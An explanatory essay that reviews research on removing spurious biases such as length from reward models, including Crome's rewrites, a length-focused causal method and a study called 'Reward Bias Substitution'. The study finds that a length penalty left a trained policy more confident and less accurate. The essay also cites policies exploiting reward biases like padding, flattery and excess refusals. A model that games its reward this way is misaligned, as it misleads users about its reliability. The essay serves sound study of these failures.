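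The choice of rewriter matters as well. When the open model Gemma 3 replaced Gemini as the model that names attributes and rewrites answers, accuracy fell from 87.8% to 85.2%, a drop half as large as Crome's advantage over RRM.

### A table about global warming

The appendix gives a worked example of the rewrites, in which the user asks for a table with two potential causes of global warming. Gemini lists the attributes that matter, from most to least important, as accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness.

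The prompt asked for mutually exclusive attributes, but these overlap. The lists for accuracy, completeness and clarity all include an explanation of how each cause warms the planet, so adding or removing that explanation changes all three attributes, however careful the edit.

The rewrite meant to make the chosen answer less clear deletes 35 words, including the sentence about gases trapping heat and the example of cleared forests, and leaves the rest unchanged. The result is shorter, less detailed and less complete, but I don't think most readers would call it less clear.

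In the rewrite for conciseness, Gemini padded the chosen answer with repetition and a cheerful opening, as intended, but it also added an explanation that contradicts the sentence before it. In the original, cleared land reflects less sunlight, while in the addition the sunlight "is reflected back, causing warming". A reward model could learn from this pair to penalise padding, chattiness or false statements about physics.

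Both rewrites passed the automatic check, in which a language model is instructed to fail any rewrite that changes another attribute. The check rejected one of the ten rewrites, in which Gemini deleted the table's header while trying to make the other answer more concise. One example isn't enough to estimate how often the check misses side effects. But the clarity rewrite is an ordinary edit with an obvious side effect, so I expect many more like it in the training data.

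### What the tie pairs can repair

Srivastava and colleagues expect such side effects. In their diagrams, some spurious attributes get "dragged along" when a quality attribute changes, and they say that the two are very hard to separate. They also show mathematically that a reward model can find the true attributes with little interference from spurious ones, but their proof assumes that the spurious attributes stay exactly the same in every rewritten pair. This is the isolation we are trying to test, so the proof can't be evidence for it.

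The tie pairs are therefore the main defence against side effects. Take the detailed and the short bread answers. Under the bread question the detailed one should win, and under the question about serial connections they should tie. Now imagine three reward models:

- Model A gives 1 point for detail, but only if the answer is relevant.
- Model B gives 0.5 points for detail and 0.5 for length, again only if the answer is relevant.
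- Model C gives 0.5 points for detail if the answer is relevant, and 0.5 for length whether it is relevant or not.

| | Score gap, bread question | Score gap, serial connections |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 0 |
| Model B | 1 | 0 |
| Model C | 1 | 0.5 |

The tie pair penalises Model C, as it should. But models A and B have the same score gaps under both questions, so they get the same loss. Model B still rewards length whenever the answer is relevant. Almost everything a policy writes during training is at least relevant to the prompt, so the length bias would still distort training.

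The reason is that a tie under an unrelated question treats good and spurious attributes alike. When the question is about cables and the answer is about bread, neither detail nor length should count, so a reward model can't learn from the tie which of them should count when the question is about bread. Srivastava and colleagues give an example that makes the same point, though they don't draw this conclusion. They write that if a reward model has wrongly learned to favour bullet points, training on the ties makes it reward them only in relevant answers. Such a model would still favour a relevant answer with bullet points over an equally good one without them.

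A padded answer to the bread question, with more words but no more detail than the short answer, would distinguish the two models. Model A would score both answers the same, while Model B would score the padded one 0.5 higher.

In practice, a neural network may not learn anything as specific as Model B. Ignoring length altogether might be easier to learn than using it only for relevant answers. Adding the ties raises the RewardBench score by 1.9 points, so they help, but this result doesn't show which of the two behaviors the network learned.

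In a more direct test, Srivastava and colleagues selected 761 RewardBench pairs in which the correct answer was at least 100 tokens shorter than the wrong one. The plain model chose correctly in 63.5% of them, RRM in 67.7% and Crome in 83.2%. Crome's accuracy hardly changed with the size of the length gap.

The ties may not explain this result. A model that always picks the shorter answer would get 100% on this test, so it needs a companion test in which the longer answer is correct. Crome's training data can also include pairs that directly teach it about length. Conciseness was one of Gemini's five attributes in the global warming example, so that pair trained Crome to score a padded answer lower. Comparing Crome trained with and without the tie pairs on these 761 examples would help to show which pairs were responsible.

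### A filter that depends on the outcome

Before training, Srivastava and colleagues discard most of the new pairs. A baseline reward model, trained on the original data, gives each pair a probability p that the intended winner is better. They keep the pair only if

|p − t| > 0.2

where the target t is 1 for a preference and 0.5 for a tie. An upgraded answer therefore stays in the data if the baseline gives it less than an 80% chance of being better than the original. A tie pair stays if the baseline gives either answer more than a 70% chance. Gemini's rewriting and the ties produce about 11 times as many pairs as the original dataset, and roughly a quarter of them survive the filter and the quality check.

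This filter makes sense for training, because pairs the baseline already gets right add little and the filter keeps the ones it gets wrong. But it selects pairs by their scores, and the scores are the outcome we would use to measure an attribute's effect. Selecting on them can create a pattern that the rewriting did not introduce.

Suppose that every upgrade makes an answer more accurate, and that half of the upgrades make it longer and half make it shorter. Length and accuracy are then unrelated in the rewritten pairs. The baseline gives 1 point to the more accurate answer and 1 point to the longer one.

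| Upgraded answer is | Score gap | Baseline's probability | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 1 + 1 = 2 | 88% | discards it |
| Shorter | 1 − 1 = 0 | 50% | keeps it |

After filtering, every upgraded answer is shorter than its original. A reward model can therefore lower its loss on these pairs by preferring short answers, even though the rewriter did not tend to shorten answers. If the original data favoured long answers, the two biases may roughly cancel. That would help the developer and might explain part of the improvement on the 761 pairs, but it would not mean that any rewrite had isolated accuracy.

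The filter can also increase the share of wrong labels. If 1,000 upgrades pass the quality check, 50 of them might have actually made the answer worse. The filter removes the 80% of the 950 sound pairs in which the baseline confidently prefers the upgrade, leaving 190. The baseline rarely prefers a damaged answer with confidence, so perhaps 45 of the 50 bad pairs remain. The share of wrong labels then rises from 5% to 19%. These figures are invented, and the real share depends on how good the check is, but some increase is hard to avoid because a pair on which a reasonable baseline disagrees with the label is more likely than average to be mislabeled.

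### Same content at a different length

Crome targets whatever attributes suit the question. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, concentrate on length. They took 50,000 preference pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer, and had GPT-4o-mini write two sets of variations:

- Content-fixed versions say the same thing at a different length. The instructions include adding or cutting filler, repeating a point, paraphrasing, and changing the format.
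- Length-fixed versions say something different at a similar length. The instructions include removing details and substituting other facts.

This produced about 945,000 pairs. In principle, the design is close to the comparison needed to separate the effects of detail and length, since it varies each while holding the other constant. The difficulties concern how well it holds them constant.

Two answers count as "similar" in length if they fall into the same one of five bins. One bin runs from 98 to 204 tokens, so an answer can be twice as long as another and still count as similar. The top bin runs from 377 to 5,220 tokens, though few answers are near the upper end.

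Changing an answer's length while keeping its content fixed is sometimes impossible. The content-fixed version had to match the length of the other answer in the pair, which could be up to three bins away. Shortening an answer from the top bin to fit the second-lowest bin, which ends at 98 tokens, means cutting at least 74% of it. This removes some of the content unless most of the answer was padding.

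Lengthening an answer can also change its tone or format. One original answer begins "You're right" and confirms that an album was a musician's fourth. The version with added filler tells the user they are "absolutely right" and calls the length of the musician's career "fascinating". In another version, GPT-4o-mini turned the answer into a chatty bulleted list. The prompts for changing the format explicitly suggest lists or a more casual tone. A reward model that prefers the original to one of these versions may be responding to the flattery or the bullets instead of the length.

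### A similarity check that learns from the prompts

Kim and colleagues wanted to remove pairs whose content had changed when it shouldn't have, or stayed the same when it should have changed. They trained a small language model to classify whether two answers have the same meaning. For training, they labelled every content-fixed pair as equivalent and every length-fixed pair as different.

The labels therefore record which prompt produced a pair, not whether the two answers mean the same thing. If GPT-4o-mini dropped an important fact while shortening an answer, the training data still labelled the pair as equivalent. The classifier could match nearly all the labels by learning to recognise the typical outputs of each set of prompts. This is leakage, because the classifier was trained on the assumption it was supposed to test.

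Kim and colleagues then applied the classifier to the same pairs it was trained on. It removed about 0.2% of the content-fixed pairs and 1% of the length-fixed ones. Those low rates might mean that GPT-4o-mini almost never failed, but we would expect the same rates if it had failed often. It would be much better evidence if people compared a modest sample of the pairs without knowing which prompt produced them.

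Training always treats the original answer as better than its length-fixed version, on the assumption that the changes made it worse. Nobody seems to have checked this assumption. It often holds, as when GPT-4o-mini changed "fourth studio album" to "fifth". But one of the instructions asks for relevant examples, and in the printed result GPT-4o-mini names a hit single from each of two albums. That answer is more informative than the original, yet the reward model is trained to score it lower.

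### Flipped preferences as training labels

Kim and colleagues next look for pairs in which length determined the reward model's preference. Suppose the model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B. If GPT-4o-mini shortens A to the length of B and the model then prefers B, they call this a flip. If more than half of the rewritten comparisons for a pair flip, they conclude that the model had preferred A for its length. By this rule, 47% of the pairs showed length bias.

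They then train on the flipped pairs, with B as the winner over the shortened A. Like Crome's filter, this selection favours rewrites that failed to hold the content fixed. If shortening A removed a fact that the user needed, the change in the reward model's preference is justified, but the pair still enters the training data as an example of length bias. If GPT-4o-mini shortened A without losing anything, a flip is less likely, so the pair is more likely to be left out.

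It is also unclear which model's preferences these flips reflect. Kim and colleagues identify the scoring model only as OpenLLaMA-3B, the name they use elsewhere for the untuned base model. A base model not trained on preferences would have no meaningful length bias to diagnose.

### Results close to a coin toss

The final training set has 412,286 pairs. Kim and colleagues used it to train the base model and to retrain an existing reward model. They compared the two resulting models with the original reward model and with ODIN, a method that needs no rewrites. ODIN has two outputs, one for length and one for quality, and trains them to stay separate. The last column covers human comparisons from Chatbot Arena in which people preferred a much shorter answer.

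| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Shorter answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Existing reward model | 48.6% | 29.3% | 24.9% |
| ODIN | 49.6% | 21.9% | 46.3% |
| Base model trained on the pairs | 48.6% | 27.8% | 50.8% |
| Existing model retrained on the pairs | 50.6% | 27.6% | 49.3% |

Kim and colleagues emphasise the last column, where retraining raised accuracy from about 25% to 49%. The 25% suggests that the reward model strongly preferred long answers before retraining. But random guessing would score 50%, so the retrained model could just as easily have stopped distinguishing between long and concise answers as learned to value concise ones.

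The RewardBench results point to the less flattering explanation. Before retraining, the model got 72% of ordinary chat questions and 33% of safety questions right. After retraining, its accuracy was between 49% and 53% in all four categories. Kim and colleagues correctly describe this as more balanced performance, but random guessing would also score about 50% in every category.

The existing reward model's published RewardBench 2 average of 25.0% appears to be wrong. Its five category scores average 29.3%, so the table uses that figure. With this correction, neither model trained on the rewritten pairs beats the existing model. Retraining only a small set of added parameters gave a score of 28.8% but left the length bias unchanged.

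The retrained model did learn something. Its accuracy on the factuality questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 36% to 46%, which is far above chance and too large a change to be noise. Many of its training pairs set an original answer against a version with altered facts, so this is a plausible gain. It came with losses on mathematics, precise instructions and staying on topic. (Policies trained with the new reward models wrote much shorter answers and won more comparisons, which is a separate question from whether the pairs isolated length.)

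### Useful pairs and isolated pairs

A pair is useful if training on it makes a reward model better at choosing the right answer. It is isolated if its two versions differ in the target attribute and in no other attribute that affects the score. A pair can have one property without the other.

A reward model can learn about one attribute from rewrites that also change others, as long as those side effects don't consistently point in one direction. For example, 1,000 rewrites might all improve an answer's accuracy, while half also add a compliment and the other half remove one. No pair of original and rewritten answers isolates accuracy, since each pair differs in two ways. But compliments don't predict the preferred answer across the whole set, so a reward model trained on all of it will learn about accuracy.

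Conversely, Crome may discard a pair that does isolate a single attribute. For example, a rewrite of the bread answer might correct the cooling time and leave every other word alone. If the baseline already gives the corrected version a 95% chance of being better, Crome discards the pair. Its filter favours pairs that the baseline doesn't already predict confidently, whether or not the rewrite changed only one attribute.

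A side effect of rewriting can even raise a reward model's benchmark score. Suppose every accuracy upgrade also adds a hedge, and correct answers on the benchmark tend to hedge more than wrong ones. A reward model that learned only to prefer hedges would then score higher. The same risk exists whenever the benchmark's correct answers and the rewriter's upgrades share a style, which is likely if language models wrote both.

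The gain could also come from the rewriter's knowledge. Gemini needs knowledge of the facts to improve or damage an answer's accuracy, and the reward model receives some of that knowledge through the labels. To test whether Crome simply copies its teacher, Srivastava and colleagues ran Gemini and Gemma 3 on RewardBench. The reward models trained on each model's rewrites were 2.9 and 2.2 points more accurate than their respective teachers, so copying can't be the whole explanation. But a reward model can outperform its teacher by combining the teacher's knowledge with 60,000 existing preference pairs, even if the rewrites don't isolate a single attribute.

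I think Crome's gains are good evidence that its training data is useful but weak evidence that its rewrites isolate their targets. RRM improved the same models without rewriting, and rewrites along attributes chosen for being irrelevant apparently improved them too. A more direct test would have Crome score answers written by people to several hundred questions. Each question would have four answers, as in the bread example, with a short and a padded version of both a plain and a detailed answer. If adding detail raised the scores and padding left them unchanged, we would know that the reward model had learned to separate detail from length, even if the rewrites it was trained on didn't separate them.

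## Policies trained after one attribute is corrected

A reward model that has learned to separate detail from length can still train a worse policy. Once the reward model stops preferring length, the policy can no longer gain reward through length alone, and training may push it harder towards another attribute, such as sounding confident. *Reward Bias Substitution* is named after this effect, in which correcting a reward model for one attribute shifts the policy towards a different, correlated spurious attribute while its answers get no better, or get worse.

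### Two collections of answers

Researchers check a correction on a fixed collection of prompts and answers, such as the pairs in RewardBench or a set of rewrites. The audit distribution is the mix of answers in that collection. The policy distribution is the mix of answers that the policy writes after training. They differ because training makes high-scoring answers more common. In the standard set-up, training maximises

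average score − β × (distance from the reference policy)

The reference policy is the language model as it was before this training, and β sets how strongly training holds the new policy close to it. The best policy under this rule gives each answer a probability proportional to

(probability under the reference policy) × exp(score / β)

In an invented example, a reward model adds one point for each standard deviation of length, confidence and accuracy, but the developer cares only about accuracy, so length and confidence are spurious. The reference policy's longer answers tend to be slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.3) and less confident (−0.5) because they contain more hedges. Confidence and accuracy are unrelated. The developer measures the weight of length on the audit answers, finds that it is 1, and subtracts the length term from the reward.

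If the attributes follow normal distributions and β is 1, training shifts each attribute's average by the sum of its correlations with all the attributes, each multiplied by the reward model's weight on that attribute. Before the correction, average length shifts by 1 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 standard deviations.

| | Weight before | Weight after | Policy's shift before | Policy's shift after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
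| Length | 1 | 0 | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| Confidence | 1 | 1 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 1 | +1.3 | +1.0 |

After the correction for length, the policy's shift towards confidence doubled and its gain in accuracy shrank, even though the weight of length on the audit answers was zero and the other weights were unchanged. The reward for length had favoured long, hedged answers, which kept confidence down and were slightly more accurate.

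### A length penalty for a small Llama model

The researchers produced a case like this with a real policy. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, on UltraFeedback prompts with a Skywork reward model. Their training algorithm, GRPO, has the policy write several answers to each prompt (four here) and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. They changed the reward to

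reward = reward model's score − λ × (tokens / 100)

and set λ to 0 (no penalty), 4 or 8. At λ = 8, an answer of 200 tokens loses 16 points. Each setting had four random seeds, which made 12 training runs. The penalty is a plain subtraction and involves no rewrites, so the experiment bears on single-attribute correction in general.

They then tested the policies on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz with free-form answers. On TriviaQA, each policy also had to state how likely its answer was to be right.

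| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended. At λ = 8, the policy's quiz accuracy was also 15 points lower than without the penalty, while its stated confidence rose by 4 points. The chance that a right answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%, so confidence became a poorer guide to correctness. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have judged the correction a success. The penalty made no significant difference in a test of sycophancy, where the user questions the model's first answer.

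Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they were before training, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the damage. There is weaker evidence that the policy changed because the reward model rewarded confidence. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, but 15 of those points came from lower accuracy. The researchers didn't test whether confident answers earned more reward in these runs, and they didn't count refusals. They measured confidence as a number stated in a quiz, which may not match how confident ordinary answers sound. The 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 is wide, from 29% to 52%, and the experiment covers only one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts.

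The side effect may well vary from case to case. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment by Miao and colleagues, who trained three other models with the same kind of penalty and a different reward model. The remaining fault was over-cautious refusals, though Miao and colleagues showed this only through examples.

### What a fixed benchmark can't establish

In the invented case, the outcome depended on correlations in the reference policy's answers, which the audit did not cover. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves this dependence by keeping the reward model, the correction, the audit answers and the true reward the same and changing only the reference policy. The table follows the proof's construction, with one sign reversed so that confidence rises, and its third row is the invented case.

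| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Any score computed from the audit answers is identical in all four rows because nothing in the audit has changed. This includes ranking accuracy, win rates and measures of how much the reward model relies on each attribute. Knowing the true quality of every audit answer, or adding more answers or attributes to the audit, wouldn't make the scores differ between rows.

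The result is almost obvious, since a test that ignores the reference policy can't distinguish one reference policy from another. The result rules out a guarantee, but benchmarks can still be informative. Wen and colleagues, whom the paper cites, optimised policies against ten reward models and compared the results with the models' RewardBench accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.75 when the reward model picked the best of several answers and 0.61 with reinforcement learning.

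The proof also requires audit answers that don't come from the reference policy. If the answers do come from that policy and β is known, researchers can weight each answer by exp(score / β) to estimate what the trained policy would write. With β = 1, an answer that scores 5 points higher than another counts 148 times as much, so the estimate can depend on a few rare answers.

A matching theorem states what evidence would be enough. Researchers need one policy optimised for the original reward model and one for the corrected version. They then compare the average true quality of the two policies' answers, and the average of every spurious attribute other than the target. These differences identify the right row of the table, which is hardly surprising, because the outcomes are defined by them. Most of the difficulty is in the assumptions:

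- Both policies are exact optima of the training objective.
- Scores and attributes stay within bounds, and no attribute is a combination of the others.
- Almost every answer has a counterpart that differs in one listed attribute and matches it in the rest.
- The researchers can measure true quality and know which attributes are spurious.

The third assumption is doubtful for detail and length. The paper's own example is that a very short answer has no room for many exclamation marks. The definition of substitution is also broad, covering any change in another spurious attribute, even a decrease. In the published version of the proof, the correction makes the policy rely less on the second spurious attribute, which a developer might welcome.

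### Two published length corrections

The researchers also retested two existing corrections on five reward models. They had a small Llama model write 64 answers to each prompt and used the reward model to select the highest-scoring one, instead of training a policy.

One correction, a calibration, fits a curve of score against length over a whole collection of answers and subtracts it. The other, by Fein and colleagues, finds a direction in the reward model's internal activations that separates long from short answers to the same prompt, and removes it. (Three people worked on both that paper and the retest.)

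Calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers to AlpacaEval, a set of general prompts. But the reward model picks among answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the correlation's average size rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

Correcting a reward for length can create a bias against length. Suppose a recipe question has answers of 100 and 120 words that both score 1, and an essay question has answers of 500 and 520 words that both score 3. Length makes no difference within either question, but a line fitted to all four scores rises by about 0.1 points per 20 words. Subtracting that line from the scores makes the longer answer to each question score about 0.1 lower than the shorter one.

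In the table below, the win rate is how often a judge preferred answers picked by the corrected reward model to those picked by the original, after adjusting for length.

| Reward model | Correlation within prompts: original | Calibrated | Direction removed | Win rate: calibrated | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
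| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Calibration made the selected answers significantly worse for two reward models and better for two, by small amounts. It also cut the Allen model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 71.5% to 67.9%. Removing the direction helped four of the five reward models. The exception was the Allen model, where this method produced the lowest win rate in the table even though it brought the correlation with the target attribute close to zero among answers to the same prompt. Those are the answers that selection compares, so even a good measurement on them didn't predict the result.

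Length was the only attribute the researchers tracked in this test, so the losses could come from substitution or from overcorrection. Calibration did better in its original tests, where policies trained on calibrated scores gained roughly 7 to 9.5 points in length-controlled win rate.

### Thirty papers without the full evidence

*Reward Bias Substitution* surveys 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. In five of them, quality fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these five is the retest above. Twelve reported better policies but didn't track a stated list of other spurious attributes. The remaining 13 didn't isolate the correction's effect on a policy. None of the 30 measured how confident the trained policy was.

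The evidence is missing here, and many of the corrections may have worked without side effects. Two of the twelve train on rewrites. Crome raised its policy's length-controlled win rate from 52.4% to 59.9%, and the length-focused rewrites by Kim and colleagues raised theirs from 19.0% to 37.2%. Crome's developers did check refusals. When its reward model picked the best of several answers, the refusal rate on harmless prompts was 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points higher than with the plain reward model. The change is small, but detecting it required examining the selected answers.

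*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* reports, by contrast, that correcting for length, sycophancy and format also improved the trained policies. The survey counts it among the 13 because its results mix the removal of bias with general improvement on tasks. That is a fair reason not to certify the paper, but its result is still evidence against the idea that corrections usually make policies worse.

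Other successes were measured on fixed pairs of answers. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) intervenes on a reward model's neurons. This improved accuracy on RewardBench pairs in which the better answer was shorter or had fewer exclamation marks. Overall accuracy held up, so the reward model hadn't just switched to preferring short answers. The impossibility result still applies, because this is a test on audit answers.

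### What a perfect rewrite would miss

If a language model could change an answer's length and nothing else, its rewrites in the invented case would correctly measure the reward model's weight on length as 1 before the correction and 0 afterwards. The policy trained after the correction would still become more confident and less accurate. A pair of answers that differ only in length shows how the reward model responds to that one change in one text, but the policy can change everything about its answers at once.

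The reward's response to an attribute may also differ for other texts. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence that reward rises with length only up to roughly 100 tokens and then levels off. Lengthening answers from 50 to 100 tokens would then show a strong effect that may be almost absent at 170 to 200 tokens, the range in the penalty experiment. The researchers simulated a similar curved relation and derived a correction in the same way from each of two sets of audit answers. The correction lowered the true reward by 0.10 when the audit answers had an average amount of the target attribute, and raised it by 0.14 when they had 1.5 standard deviations less.

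Training pairs have the same limit. When He and colleagues add a behaviour to rejected answers, they check that the rewriter inserted it and that the chosen answer is still better. Both checks cover only the pair, so a policy trained with the corrected reward model could still move to a behaviour that nobody made pairs for.

The reward model may have many other biases. Zifan Wang, Iván Arcuschin and Arthur Conmy used rewrites of unchanged length to test the Skywork reward model from the penalty experiment. Of 17 candidate attributes, the model rewarded 10 that a language-model judge disliked, including triple spaces between words and invented quotations from a named official. They caution that a policy does not necessarily learn every bias of its reward model. Rewrites can therefore suggest which attributes to watch, but researchers have to examine the policy's own answers to see which ones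 it has learned.

### Checks on the policy

*Reward Bias Substitution* recommends several checks for anyone who claims to have removed a bias:

- Train a policy briefly with the corrected reward model, or use it to pick the best of several answers. Then report the changes in quality and, at a minimum, in length, confidence and sycophancy. The judge of quality should not share the reward model's criteria.
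- Repeat this with at least two reference policies from different model families.
- Derive the correction from at least two audit collections, for example one labelled by people and one by a language model, and see whether the outcome changes.
- Measure the target attribute's effect within prompts as well as across them.
- Report the spread of the reward model's scores before and after. Doubling every score leaves all rankings unchanged but affects training as much as halving β.
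- If quality falls, try weaker versions of the correction. If one of them improves on the original reward model, the full correction was too strong. If none does, it probably removed useful information, as a length correction would if it also penalised detail.

If a correction passes, developers can conclude only that it caused no substitution among the attributes they measured. Developers who use rewrites could also rewrite a sample of the newly trained policy's answers and measure the effects again, because the reward model now has to score those answers.
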